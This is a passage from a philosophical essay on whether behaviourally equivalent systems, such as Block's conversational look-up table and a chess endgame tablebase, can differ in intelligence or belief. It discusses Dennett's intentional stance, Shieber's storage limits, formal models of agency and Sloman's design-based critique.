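The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) describes a machine like the second one. He assumes that for every possible interrogation of Alice, up to a reasonable length, there is a fact about how she would answer the next question. A finite list of those answers is then possible, and a machine that used it would do as well as Alice in Turing's test. Pruss needs the list only to be possible, so nobody has to know what is on it. Actually recording the answers would be much harder, because Alice would have to begin each conversation with no memory of the others. The recorders would need either a fresh copy of her every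 time or a computer model of her.

By Block's reasoning, none of the three machines is intelligent, because each finds its replies by matching strings. Their histories affect only who gets credit for the replies. A good joke shows a programmer's wit if it comes from the first machine, Alice's if it comes from the second, and nobody's if it comes from the third.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) is concerned with consciousness rather than intelligence, and his main question is where the giant look-up table (GLUT) came from. A table that talks like a person is extraordinarily improbable, so he wants to know what caused this one to exist out of all the possible tables, although philosophers don't usually have to explain the origins of the objects in their thought experiments.

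The most obvious way to produce the table is to compute it from a specification of a human brain. The machine would then talk about its inner life because of a conscious process, and Yudkowsky compares it to a mobile phone transmitting a caller's words. (He adds that filling the table would mean creating vast numbers of people, most of whom would go mad because their inputs made no sense.) If somebody instead generated tables at random and picked one that talked like a person, the picker was probably conscious, and the machine is again like a phone. Yudkowsky replies to a philosopher who insists that the right table came out by luck that the philosopher has selected it by choosing to imagine it.

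If the table really did arise by chance, Yudkowsky says that in his opinion it wouldn't be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. His verdict rests on a conviction about mechanism much like Block's, since a chance table has no origin to trace. Tracing the origin does explain why the machine's words resemble those of conscious people, but it doesn't establish on its own whether the machine is conscious too. Psy-Kosh, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, made this point by asking why the same reasoning wouldn't locate an artificial intelligence's consciousness in the process that generated it. Block would answer that an artificial intelligence may have the right kind of mechanism and a table does not, but that answer is about how they work now.

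McDermott disagrees with both of them about the second machine. He supposes that cognitive science might one day produce an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind, complete with beliefs, and he sets phenomenal consciousness aside. He then transforms the model in steps, much as a compiler speeds up software by doing some of the work in advance. The original model takes a remark and works out a reply. Since the number of possible remarks is finite, he can replace this general instruction with a separate branch for each remark, with the reply worked out beforehand and stored there. Repeating this for every later remark eventually produces a program that only compares the conversation so far with stored strings. The program no longer has the original model's record that Bertha's husband is called Herb, but the answer "Herb" is stored in every branch where somebody asks for his name.

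No step changes what the program can do within the hour. McDermott asks at what point it stopped being intelligent, finds no plausible answer, and concludes that the table has whatever mental states the model had. But the lack of a clear stopping point doesn't show that nothing was lost, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. More importantly, each step moves some of the working out of replies from the conversation to the preparation, until all of it is done beforehand. That doesn't matter if only the program's capacities matter, which Block denies. McDermott himself calls the end of the process "behaviorist heaven", where every belief amounts to a huge set of dispositions. Someone who already rejects behaviourism will think that the beliefs disappeared along the way.

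He has a better argument against the idea that anything a tree can describe must be trivial. Any digital computer that runs for a fixed time has a finite number of possible states. If it never returns to an earlier state, a tree can represent everything it might do, however sophisticated its program. But the tree doesn't show how the computer gets from one state to the next. Block's machine is unimpressive because it physically contains the list and looks up its replies there, and a list that merely describes what Aunt Bertha would say doesn't make her any less impressive.

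McDermott treats the first machine differently. He imagines an actor who answers the judge live in the character of Aunt Bertha, which would obviously be cheating. Next he imagines a crowd of actors who each prepare an answer to a different possible remark, so that an answer is ready whatever the judge says. Larger crowds can stay two remarks ahead, then three, and finally record the whole tree of possible remarks and answers before the conversation begins. He sees no point at which the judge stops communicating with the actors, so he disqualifies any table that people wrote.

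| Where the entries came from | Block on the machine | Yudkowsky on the consciousness behind the talk | McDermott on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Unintelligent; the wit is theirs | In the programmers, by the same reasoning | Disqualified, because it transmits the writers' thoughts |
| Alice, or a model of her | Unintelligent; the wit is hers | In Alice or the model | Has whatever mental states the model had |
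| Chance | Unintelligent; the wit is nobody's | Nowhere, if it really was chance | Nobody can rule out that it has mental states |

Block gives the same verdict on the machine in every case, but McDermott's verdict changes even though the machines are identical inside. This is harmless if his ban on tables written by people is only a rule about fair entries to a test. But if he means that the first machine lacks beliefs which the second has, he is making design history part of what it takes to have beliefs. That is hard to reconcile with his view that the second machine has beliefs because it can do everything the model could do.

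### How large the table would be

Suppose a conversation has thirty exchanges and the interrogator chooses each remark from 100,000 possibilities. With one stored reply per remark, the tree has 100,000 branches after the first exchange, 100,000^2 after the second, and 100,000^30 = 10^150 after the thirtieth. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The tree would have that many branches after sixteen exchanges, and storing it after thirty would require each atom to hold about 10^70 branches.

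A hundred thousand possible remarks is a very low estimate. Block considers an objection based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of these make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 strings. The tree version is much smaller, because only the interrogator's fifty sentences create new branches, but it still has 10^750 strings. *GAZP vs. GLUT* limits the conversation to twenty remarks of ten words each in Basic English, which has 850 words. That gives 850^200, or about 7.6 × 10^585, possible conversations.

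McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters at a time. There are about 7 × 10^988 strings of that length, nearly all of them gibberish. When he restricts the judge to common words, with a little room for names and punctuation, he still gets about 10^367 possible remarks. Fifty exchanges then need (10^367)^50 = 10^18,350 branches. (McDermott prints 10^17,500, which looks like a slip in the multiplication.)

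John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces perfect Chinese replies by following instructions in a book. In a reply to Searle, *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque replaced conversation with addition, where it is much clearer what counts as a correct answer. In his version, someone who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number on the list gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and after following all twenty, the person finds the total and copies it out. The book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Even if the universe had 10^100 atoms, which Levesque assumes as a generous figure, each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries.

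Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten grid of the sums of single digits and instructions for using it column by column, carrying the remainder to the left. Levesque says that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if nobody tells her that this is what she is doing. The grid is itself a look-up table, and most people likewise learn 8 × 7 = 56 by heart. So a system can use stored answers and still know how to add. The problem with Book A is that it stores the whole answer to every possible question in advance.

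Levesque concludes that it is empty to claim someone could simulate addition by look-up "in principle", because Book A can't exist. But he agrees that a person who somehow had the book could produce correct sums without knowing how to add, which is all Block needs a counterexample to show.

### What a limit on size lets a judge infer

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceptually possible and that passing Turing's test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he finds that very little would have to be added to the test to exclude the machine.

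Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, starts from a revised definition of intelligence that Block had already discussed. Dennett had suggested to Block that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without an "exponential explosion" of search, so the resources it needs must not multiply with every extra step. Shieber applies the restriction to storage, because it is the table's size that grows exponentially. Block had objected that any such condition concedes psychologism, since it concerns what happens inside the system. Shieber doesn't dispute this, but argues that a judge can find out from behaviour alone whether a system meets the condition, provided that she knows how much it could store.

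Shieber measures conversation in bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table with room for *N* entries can cover every possible conversation only up to a length of log₂ *N* bits. Physicists' estimates imply that the universe can hold at most about 10^120 bits of information, which Shieber rounds up to 10^200. A table with that many entries could cover conversations of about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, so 670 bits is about 140 words. People speak around 200 words a minute, so a table the size of the universe would cover less than a minute of conversation.

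The supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) refines the figure. If each of the smallest volumes that physicists ordinarily consider could store one bit, a memory the size of the universe could support a conversation of about 37 seconds. A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds, because the length of the conversation grows with the logarithm of the storage. But signals would take billions of years to cross such a memory, so Shieber also requires the machine to consult its memory within the time of the conversation, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words.

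A judge can't try every possible conversation, so she also needs a way to generalise from a sample. Shieber supposes that a system has a general capacity if it can reply sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge tests it on a thousand sequences chosen at random and passes it if it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them. A system that could handle fewer than half of all sequences would pass less than once in 10^27 attempts. The test therefore rules out both random typing and a table that is much too small.

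Levesque's example of adding lists of numbers shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. He considers a table with 10^20 answers, about as many as anyone could store when he wrote. It would contain the total for only one list in 10^180. So if a judge picks a list at random and the system gives the right total, she can practically rule out that it looked the total up. She has learned something about the system's mechanism without opening it, though not how it adds.

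The inference depends on the questions being unpredictable. If the builders know roughly what judges will ask, they can store answers to those questions and leave out the rest. Block himself thought that a fairly small set of trees, together with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's, might converse as well as most people do, since people get bored, misread sentences and ramble. McDermott doubts it, and he insists that nobody who appeals to a look-up table may shrink it with unspecified tricks. For example, a judge may give her name and warn that she will ask for it later. A pure table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every name she might have given. A program that stores the name and retrieves it when asked needs only one copy, but it already has some memory of what people tell it. He thinks that to save much space, the programmers would have to solve the hard problems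 of meaning and conversation that the table was supposed to avoid.

None of these calculations refutes Block's conceptual point. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition fails if it gives the wrong answer about a merely possible case. He also imagines a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the tapes fit into a volume the size of a human head. People with exactly our psychology could live there, but Shieber's test would no longer exclude a table, even though the machine would be the same. Shieber shows that, because physics limits storage, behaviour has strong evidential bearing on internal design. That doesn't make behaviour part of what makes a system intelligent, and Block's argument is about whether internal design has constitutive bearing on intelligence.

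The test also excludes very little apart from tables. Shieber notes that a system that can't pass by itself could pass by playing the judge in another test at the same time and relaying the messages, which is Jones's method at chess. Some devices that Block suspected of being mindless also don't need an enormous memory. One of them computes the paths of all the particles in your body and uses the result to make a robot do what you would do. If it can do this for an hour, it can do it for ten years with the same equipment, because it only has to keep solving the same equations. Block thought that such a machine would not be intelligent, even if it simulated your psychology instead of your particles, though he called his case incomplete. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that this conclusion went too far.

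## What the intentional stance says when behaviour is the same

Block's argument requires that two systems could behave identically although only one of them thinks. If Dennett is right, two systems could not behave identically while only one of them has beliefs. *True Believers* holds that the success of the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer. Dennett says the same about particular beliefs, so a system believes that it is raining if that belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of the system as a rational agent. His 1988 *Précis of The Intentional Stance* adds that anything predictable in this way is an intentional system "whatever its innards".

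*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) retells Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's program has the same functional organisation as Mary's mind. Sally's program gives the same outputs as Ruth's but uses a quite different computational strategy. We can predict either robot's actions equally well by attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to it, so all three are alike from the intentional stance. Dennett allows that Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's, so the example doesn't require their behaviour to be exactly the same.

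The same reasoning applies if Sally's program is a look-up table. If two systems always do the same thing in the same circumstances, any prediction true of one is true of the other. Aunt Bertha is a believer, so a table that matches her must count as one too, at least while the match lasts. An hour of conversation offers plenty to predict, such as that the machine will say "Herb" when asked the name of Bertha's husband, however the question is worded.

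The musical robot and the lectern both fail because the stance doesn't help predict either. A single correct prediction doesn't count for much. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, says he used the word "voluminously" for this reason. Someone who takes the stance toward a person can produce any number of new predictions on the spot, and most of them do much better than chance.

### When a pattern is real

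Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains more exactly the difference between finding a pattern and imagining one. He prints ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, and adds varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Saying "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then listing the exceptions takes fewer, unless there is so much noise that the exceptions make this description no shorter. Dennett uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, by which a series is random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. On this account, a pattern is real whenever a shorter description exists, even if nobody ever finds it.

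This test shows why the robot's "Rudolph" is not a sign of anything. With twelve equally likely pitches, each note takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits to record, so seven notes take 25.1 bits. Someone might try to shorten a long record of the robot's seven-note melodies by replacing famous tunes with their names. Identifying one of a thousand such tunes takes only about 10 bits, but the record must also specify which try produced it. The robot plays one of those tunes about once in 35,832 tries, so specifying the try takes about 15.1 bits. The total is again 25.1 bits, so using the names doesn't shorten the record.

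Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off, to show the opposite case. At each step, a cell keeps its state if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. Under these rules, someone could build a computer out of moving clusters of cells and have it play chess against itself. By one estimate Dennett quotes, a computer that could also copy itself would need about 10^13 cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide. An observer who knew only the rule for cells could predict everything by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could predict the next move by working out the best one in her head. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break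 the machine, but she would save an enormous amount of effort.

Different processes can produce the same pattern. Dennett makes his first set of striped frames by printing sharp stripes and adding noise, and his second by scattering dots around five centres and repeatedly sharpening the contrast. Someone looking closely can still tell the sets apart, because the edges of the stripes fall in slightly different places. But Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference and call both sets striped, even with good evidence about which process was used.

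The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagrees with Dennett about belief. On Fodor's view, as Dennett describes it, beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour corresponds to a pattern of structures in their brains, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thinks some version of the inner language will probably turn out to exist, but he treats this as a separate empirical claim that could be false without making beliefs any less real. Nothing in a look-up table corresponds to the belief that Bertha's husband is called Herb, so the table lacks that belief by Fodor's standard, although it has it by Dennett's.

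### Dennett's replies about look-up tables

Dennett qualifies this result. In *Get Real* he says that a brain filled with sawdust or jello couldn't sustain beliefs, because a believer needs parts that can change state when its beliefs change. His critics Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne had asked whether such remarks make internal structure part of what belief is. Dennett answers that these structural requirements are "serious necessities", and that if he met a plausible believer that didn't meet them, his whole theory would be in trouble, which would worry him far more than what to call it.

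Dennett thinks philosophers who ask about merely possible machines are making a mistake about definitions. If a cow gave birth to something that matched a shark atom for atom, a biologist would treat the question of whether it was a shark as a laboured joke. Magnets attract iron and have a certain internal alignment, and physicists have never needed to decide whether something with only one of these properties would be a magnet. Dennett thinks belief is similar, because we identify believers by what they do and then look for the inner workings that explain it.

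*True Believers* suggests how behaviour constrains a system's internal workings. A simple thermostat has so few connections to the world that nothing in it is specifically about heat. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also learns to buy its own fuel. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and rules out more of the other jobs the device could be doing, until in practice only one interpretation fits.

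The additions also make the machine much harder to build. A ten per cent increase in the number of inputs or recognised words tends to multiply a system's internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The brain is finite, fast and able to keep learning, so Dennett concludes that it must represent things in a compact, extendable way. His argument resembles Shieber's about the size of a table, in that both make behaviour strong evidence about mechanism. Dennett's argument doesn't add a condition about mechanism to the definition of belief.

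Another of Dennett's replies would apply even if someone built the look-up table. In *Get Real* he denies that looking up an answer is a sign of mindlessness, since intelligent agents often solve problems in advance. Navigators, for example, go to sea with a book in which the hard trigonometry has already been done. If we learned that Oscar Wilde lay awake composing replies to things people might say, and memorised them with an index, we'd be disappointed, but the jokes would still be his and still be witty. Dennett concludes that discovering a look-up table behind a conversation shouldn't rule out an intelligent agent, although it might leave us unsure who the agent was.

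Block could agree with nearly all of this. The navigator and Wilde both think, and each either did or understood the work that the stored answers let them skip. If the intelligent agent behind the table is a team of programmers, Dennett agrees with Block about where its wit came from. But he hasn't explained why the table itself should count as a believer, as his criterion implies.

Dennett also says that a witty table could logically have had an unintelligent origin, but that in our world it would have had an intelligent one. So a table's design history is evidence for whether we should attribute intentions to it, which fits his remarks from 1971. His refusal to discuss impossible machines is a reasonable policy for science, and it lets him set aside Block's machine if Shieber is right about its size, but it doesn't let him set aside a table that somebody has actually made.

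### An endgame table and a searching engine

Chess programmers have made many endgame tablebases, which record the result of perfect play from every position with a given set of pieces. In one of the simplest endings, White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. With three pieces on 64 squares and either player to move, there are at most 64 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 524,288 positions, some of them illegal. At one byte per position, the table takes half a megabyte.

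A program computes the table by working backwards:

1. It marks every position in which Black is already checkmated.
2. It finds every position from which White can move to a marked one, and records it as a win for White, together with the number of moves needed.
3. It finds every position in which Black has at least one legal move and all of them lead to wins for White, and marks those positions as lost for Black.
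4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new. Any legal position still unmarked is a draw.

The longest win in this ending takes sixteen moves. To play, the program looks up the positions its legal moves would lead to and chooses the one with the quickest mate. Programmers have used the same method for every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. For each choice of seven pieces, a simple upper limit is 64^7 × 2, or about 8.8 trillion positions.

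These tables are possible because the best move in such an ending depends on where the pieces are and rarely on how they got there. Block's machine, by contrast, needs a separate entry for every conversation that could have led to the present remark. Black's king has up to eight moves each turn, so if the rook ending were stored that way, the tree could have 8^15, or about 35 trillion, branches by White's sixteenth move.

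A searching engine has no stored results. It tries its possible moves, Black's replies, its own next moves and so on until it finds a line that forces mate. With enough time it will find mates as quick as those in the table. If both programs choose between equally good moves by the same rule and take the same time to answer, they behave identically in this ending.

An opponent can treat either program as wanting checkmate and knowing where the pieces are. She will correctly predict that it will move its rook if her king attacks it, drive her king towards the edge of the board, and checkmate her within sixteen moves. She may not be able to predict the exact move, since finding the quickest mate is hard. Dennett thinks the stance usually works like this in chess, narrowing the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen with some merit.

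The intentional stance can't explain how either program finds its moves, and this matters when a program develops a fault or the rules change. A fault that changes one number in the table may cause a single absurd mistake and leave the program playing perfectly everywhere else, whereas a fault in the engine's rule for how rooks move may affect its play throughout the game. If the organisers limit rooks to four squares a move, a programmer can change a line or two of the engine, but she has to compute the table again. The two programs are equivalent only while they work properly and the rules stay the same, so an opponent who wants to predict what will happen otherwise needs the design stance.

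Someone who could predict the program's every move by reading the table might still fail to notice that every entry brings checkmate closer. She might conclude that the program is like the lectern and that talk of what it wants adds nothing. Dennett discusses a similar objection in *True Believers*. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's finger movements from physics alone when he orders 500 shares in General Motors. They would still miss that many other movements, by many other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

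The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter requirement in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, triggered by different sensory inputs, and doubts that we would find anything physiological that these behaviours share with one another but not with other behaviours. Describing them all as food-seeking therefore captures something they have in common that a physiological account misses. It is unclear whether the tablebase meets this requirement. One mechanical description, "look up the positions and pick the lowest number", covers everything it does. But that description leaves out what the numbers have in common, and the obvious answer is that they count the moves to mate.

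If the tablebase's moves are clever, their cleverness can't simply be traced to a person who thought of them first. Block said that each clever reply belongs to the programmer who thought of it, and Dennett said that stored answers are the product of earlier thinking. The tablebase's programmers thought of a method for filling it in, but nobody had thought of the moves in many of the larger endings.

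### What the machine is for

An opponent who takes the intentional stance toward a chess program has to attribute a goal to it, and she'll usually begin with what people built it to do. This follows Dennett's instructions for using the stance, which are to work out first what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. As Stich reports, Dennett also says that a system's beliefs are those it ought to have given, among other things, its "biography", and that its desires should reflect its biological needs.

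The intentional stance takes past experience into account because people usually learn about what they have encountered. A basic rule in *True Believers* is to attribute to a system every truth relevant to its interests that its experience so far has made available. False beliefs need a special history. For instance, Smith may believe something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever, and that Jones did not mean to deceive him.

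In Dennett's method, a system's design history therefore helps an observer guess what it is for, and its later experience helps them guess what it has had a chance to learn, but neither is part of his criterion. If a tablebase came together by accident, an observer couldn't infer its goal from its design history, but could still try out different goals and find that "it wants to checkmate me" predicts its moves best. Or suppose a programmer tried to write a program that loses to children, but got a sign wrong, and it now wins every game. Its intended purpose suggests that it wants to lose, but the prediction that it will lose fails every time, so on Dennett's account the attribution is false.

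Dennett does rely on history to explain why the stance works on people. He appeals to natural selection, as he does with the creatures on the distant planet. Stich objects that selection favours useful beliefs, not true ones. An animal that fell ill after eating something may do well to treat all similar foods as poisonous, even if most are harmless. Selection may also favour methods that are usually wrong but reliable when it matters. If so, the fact that a creature evolved is weaker evidence that it is rational than Dennett supposed.

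In *Real Patterns*, Dennett says that when two interpretations of a person are equally good, no deeper fact settles which beliefs she really has. That rules out using facts about her past as a tie-breaker, as well as facts about her brain. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret the behaviour of a woman called Ella. They mostly agree, each is right about as often as the other, and each dismisses his own failures as noise, but Brown thinks she intends to kill herself and Jones thinks she doesn't. Even if she does kill herself, Brown's interpretation need not be better overall, because Jones's may do better elsewhere. Two behaviourally equivalent systems would share the same set of equally good interpretations, even if they came to exist in completely different ways.

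### Formal models of agency

Several researchers have tried to formalise the intentional stance mathematically. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a path that a system takes. An "agent" here nearly always takes the best available action for some goal and occasionally acts at random. A "device" is any program that takes the same inputs and produces outputs of the same kind. Each class contains many hypotheses, weighted to favour simple goals over complicated ones and fast programs over slow ones. Without the penalty for slowness, one could explain everything as a device by using a program that simulates an agent.

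Write *A* for the probability that the weighted mixture of agents gives to the observed path, and *D* for the probability that the mixture of devices gives to it. If the two classes start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | path) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

If *A* is one in a thousand and *D* is one in a million, the system is an agent with probability 0.999. In experiments in a small maze, the method classified movement towards a goal as the behaviour of an agent, even when the goal changed along the way. It classified following walls and running in circles as the behaviour of devices, and random movement as neither.

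That verdict matches Dennett's about the musical robot, but the method has limits. The experiments used only four goals, which the researchers chose by hand. Some possible goals are useless, such as one that every action satisfies equally well. The model also treats mistakes as random lapses, although an average chess player trying to beat a grandmaster makes mistakes that are much less random.

The calculation uses only the path and the system's inputs, so two systems that take the same path in the same maze must get the same score, even if one looks up its moves in a table and the other searches for a route. They needn't even be behaviourally equivalent. A random walker that happens to go straight to the goal gets the same high score as a walker that was trying to get there, though its score may change when it moves again.

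McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume instead that an observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs. They represent this behaviour by a "transducer", which assigns probabilities to the possible outputs at each step. After each input and output, it becomes another transducer, which handles the next step. The system's own transducer, its "policy", turns sensor readings into actions.

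To interpret the system, the observer describes an imaginary environment that turns the system's actions into sensor readings. At each step, the environment also gives a signal of success or failure that the system can't see. McGregor and colleagues call this environment a "teleo-environment". It represents what the system supposedly believes about the world and what it supposedly wants, which is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. If no policy would do better than the system's own, the observer may treat the system as having those beliefs and that goal.

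A Bayesian observer would update these beliefs on the sensor readings and actions alone, but the system may have to be interpreted as if it also learned at each step that it hadn't yet succeeded, because success only has to happen once. Suppose someone needs at least one copy of a letter to arrive and will never hear whether it has. She should choose how to send the next copy as if the earlier ones were lost, because if one of them did arrive, her choice makes no difference.

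McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has some interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, the random robot has one in an environment where success is equally likely whatever it plays. They also prove that a system is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, provided there are no limits on its memory. The tablebase and the engine are deterministic, and so is a robot that plays middle C for ever, whose supposed goal could simply be to play nothing else.

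Dennett would not accept that as a sign of belief, because attributing the goal doesn't help anyone predict the robot. The theorem concerns which interpretations are consistent, not which are useful. But the framework is as strict as Dennett's about behaviourally equivalent systems. They must have exactly the same permitted interpretations, because these depend only on the policy. McGregor and colleagues say they are describing when a system acts as if it were an agent. They leave open whether a true agent needs something more, so Block could accept all their theorems.

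*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This definition can distinguish between systems that behave the same. In one example, a mouse can go left or right to find cheese but may slip on ice and end up on the other side. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the side it didn't choose, a mouse that knew this would head away from the cheese. Kenton and colleagues test for this adaptation using causal models that include ordinary variables, such as the mouse's choice and position, and variables for the mechanisms behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. They then ask whether changing one mechanism would change the policy.

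Suppose someone reverses the goal of the rook ending, so that White now wins by getting rid of its rook. The finished tablebase would keep playing for checkmate, so by this test it isn't an agent on its own. An engine that reads the rules from a file before each game would start trying to lose the rook. Both programs gave the same moves under the old rules, but if the rule change counts as an input, they were never behaviourally equivalent, because a full list of their responses would include what they do when the file changes.

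A change made before the system exists is a harder case. If the rules had been different from the start, the program that works backwards from checkmate would have produced a different table. A modeller who includes that program in the causal model will therefore find that the table's policy adapts, and may count the table and the program together as an agent. A modeller who starts with the finished table will find no such adaptation. The starting point also matters for a system that learns by trial and error and then stops, because changing its environment before training alters its policy, but changing it afterwards does not.

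So the definition can make agency depend on how a system came to exist, but only if the modeller includes that process in the model. Agency then depends on what the process would have produced in other circumstances, as well as what it did produce. For example, a chess tablebase that came together by accident could have the same entries and look-up program as a computed one. If the rules of chess had been different, the computation would have produced different entries, but the accident would have produced the same ones.

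## Sloman's objection that the intentional stance ignores design

Anyone who takes the intentional stance toward the endgame table and the searching engine will describe both programs the same way. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who had turned to artificial intelligence, thought a theory of mind should go further. In 1988 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* with short commentaries by other researchers, including Sloman's "Why philosophers should be designers". Linson quotes a sentence in which Sloman complains that Dennett wants the stance to deal only with "rational behavior and how to predict it", and so ignores how evolution or engineers designed the agent.

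Dennett has a design stance as well as an intentional one, which may make Sloman's complaint look odd, but Dennett offers the design stance as another way of predicting things. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, he says that people who use it rely on what they know or assume about a design, "often without making any examination of the innards". A hotel guest does this when setting an alarm clock. Sloman wants philosophers to think more like the clockmaker, who has to choose the parts and work out how they will affect one another. For minds, that means asking what someone would have to build to get a creature that can believe, want or hesitate. In a 1994 abstract reproduced on PhilPeople, Sloman describes a mind as a self-modifying control system with a hierarchy of levels of control.

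### Mistakes and their causes

The intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do. If the agent does something else, someone using only this stance can conclude that it wasn't fully rational, but can't say why. On Sloman's approach, the mistake also needs an explanation, which might be imperfect design, incomplete development, a malfunction or a learnt shortcut.

A delivery robot might keep pushing at a locked door although there is an open one two metres away. Its designers may have given it no way to record a failed attempt, it may still be building its map of the corridor, or a memory chip may have broken. It may also have learnt on earlier deliveries that this door sticks and usually opens on the third push, and so no longer look for another way through. In each case it makes the same mistake today. But the robot that can't record failures will keep making it indefinitely,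 while the one still building its map will stop once the map is finished. The one with the broken chip needs a repair, and the one that learnt to keep pushing may unlearn the habit if the door stays locked long enough.

Dennett would agree that we need the design stance to explain these robots, because he accepted in 1971 that intentional predictions fail when a design is faulty. He and Sloman disagree more about systems that are working properly. Dennett tends to treat an agent's lapses as noise around a rational pattern. Sloman argues that the same mechanism usually produces both the lapses and the sensible behaviour, so the sensible behaviour needs the same kind of explanation as the lapses.

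This is why Sloman would look for rationality in the design rather than in each piece of behaviour. *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman, 2002) describes an alarm system that receives signals from all the main parts of a mind and can interrupt any of them. It has to react quickly to danger, so it must rely on recognising patterns instead of elaborate reasoning. It will therefore sometimes make mistakes, though training may improve it.

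A deer with such an alarm system might jump at every rustle, even when she has just watched her own fawn walk into the bush. Suppose one rustle in 200 is a wolf, each jump uses one unit of energy, and an immediate jump always saves her. Jumping at all 200 rustles would use 200 units. If she first checked what she knew, she could avoid 199 of the jumps. But if the delay gave the wolf a one in ten chance of catching her, and being caught were as bad as losing 10,000 units, her expected loss would be 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 units. So the design is a good one, even though it makes her jump when she has information showing there is no need.

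Dennett could reply that the deer doesn't believe, at the moment she jumps, that the noise came from her fawn. That seems forced if she goes straight back to grazing because she saw the fawn go in. It is simpler to say that she had the belief but her alarm system didn't use it. Datteri (2026) argues more generally that one can attribute mental states to a system without attributing rationality to it, and vice versa. If that is right, Sloman can give up the assumption of rationality and still talk about beliefs.

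### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had proposed something close to the intentional stance in 1982. He argued that one can describe a computer system at a "knowledge level", above the level of its program. Such a description includes the system's goals, the actions open to it, what it knows, and a principle of rationality, under which a system that knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals will select that action. Lower levels describe how the system stores its knowledge and finds the right action. Newell also wrote one of the 1988 commentaries on Dennett, about how the two ideas are related.

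Sloman made the same complaint about the knowledge level as about the intentional stance. Both assume that the system selects its actions rationally, but many systems acquire and use information without doing so. An insect may have only mechanisms that respond automatically to triggering conditions. One can still ask what information its parts carry, where that information comes from and what it controls. Sloman therefore wanted a level of description that covers information without assuming rationality.

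Newell could accept much of this. He knew that knowledge-level predictions often fail and that we then have to look at the program. The objection is more serious for Dennett, who also used the intentional stance to explain what it is to have beliefs.

### What being undecided requires

Sloman divides the processing in a mind into three layers, which evolved at different times. Reactive mechanisms are the oldest. Deliberative mechanisms came later and let a system consider possible futures and form plans. The newest layer, which he calls meta-management, monitors and evaluates the other processes and can partly redirect them. Some animals may have only the reactive layer, or only the two older ones. Sloman argues that different architectures support different processes, so we need different mental concepts to describe them. For instance, a flea's awareness is very different from a chimpanzee's.

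Being undecided between two goals is a useful test. Consider a purely reactive robot between two chargers that stand ten metres apart. Each charger attracts it with a strength proportional to its distance, so when the robot is *x* metres from the left charger, the net pull to the right is

*k*(10 − *x*) − *kx* = *k*(10 − 2*x*).

At five metres the pull is zero. If someone pushes the robot back to four metres, a pull of 2*k* returns it to the middle, where it will stay until its battery runs out. Two springs would do the same to a ball. Nothing in the robot compares the chargers or treats either as an option, though an observer might say that it can't make up its mind.

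A woman who can't choose between two jobs may also do nothing for a week, but much more has to happen inside her. She has to keep both goals in mind, recognize that she can't have both, and be able to imagine taking each job so that she can compare them. The comparison must then end in a tie or keep changing, and something must stop her from acting on whichever goal she favors at the moment. Sloman's list of components includes most of what this requires, such as mechanisms that generate motives, others that compare them, and a filter that protects deliberation from interruption. With meta-management, she could also notice that she keeps repeating the same deliberation and decide to toss a coin.

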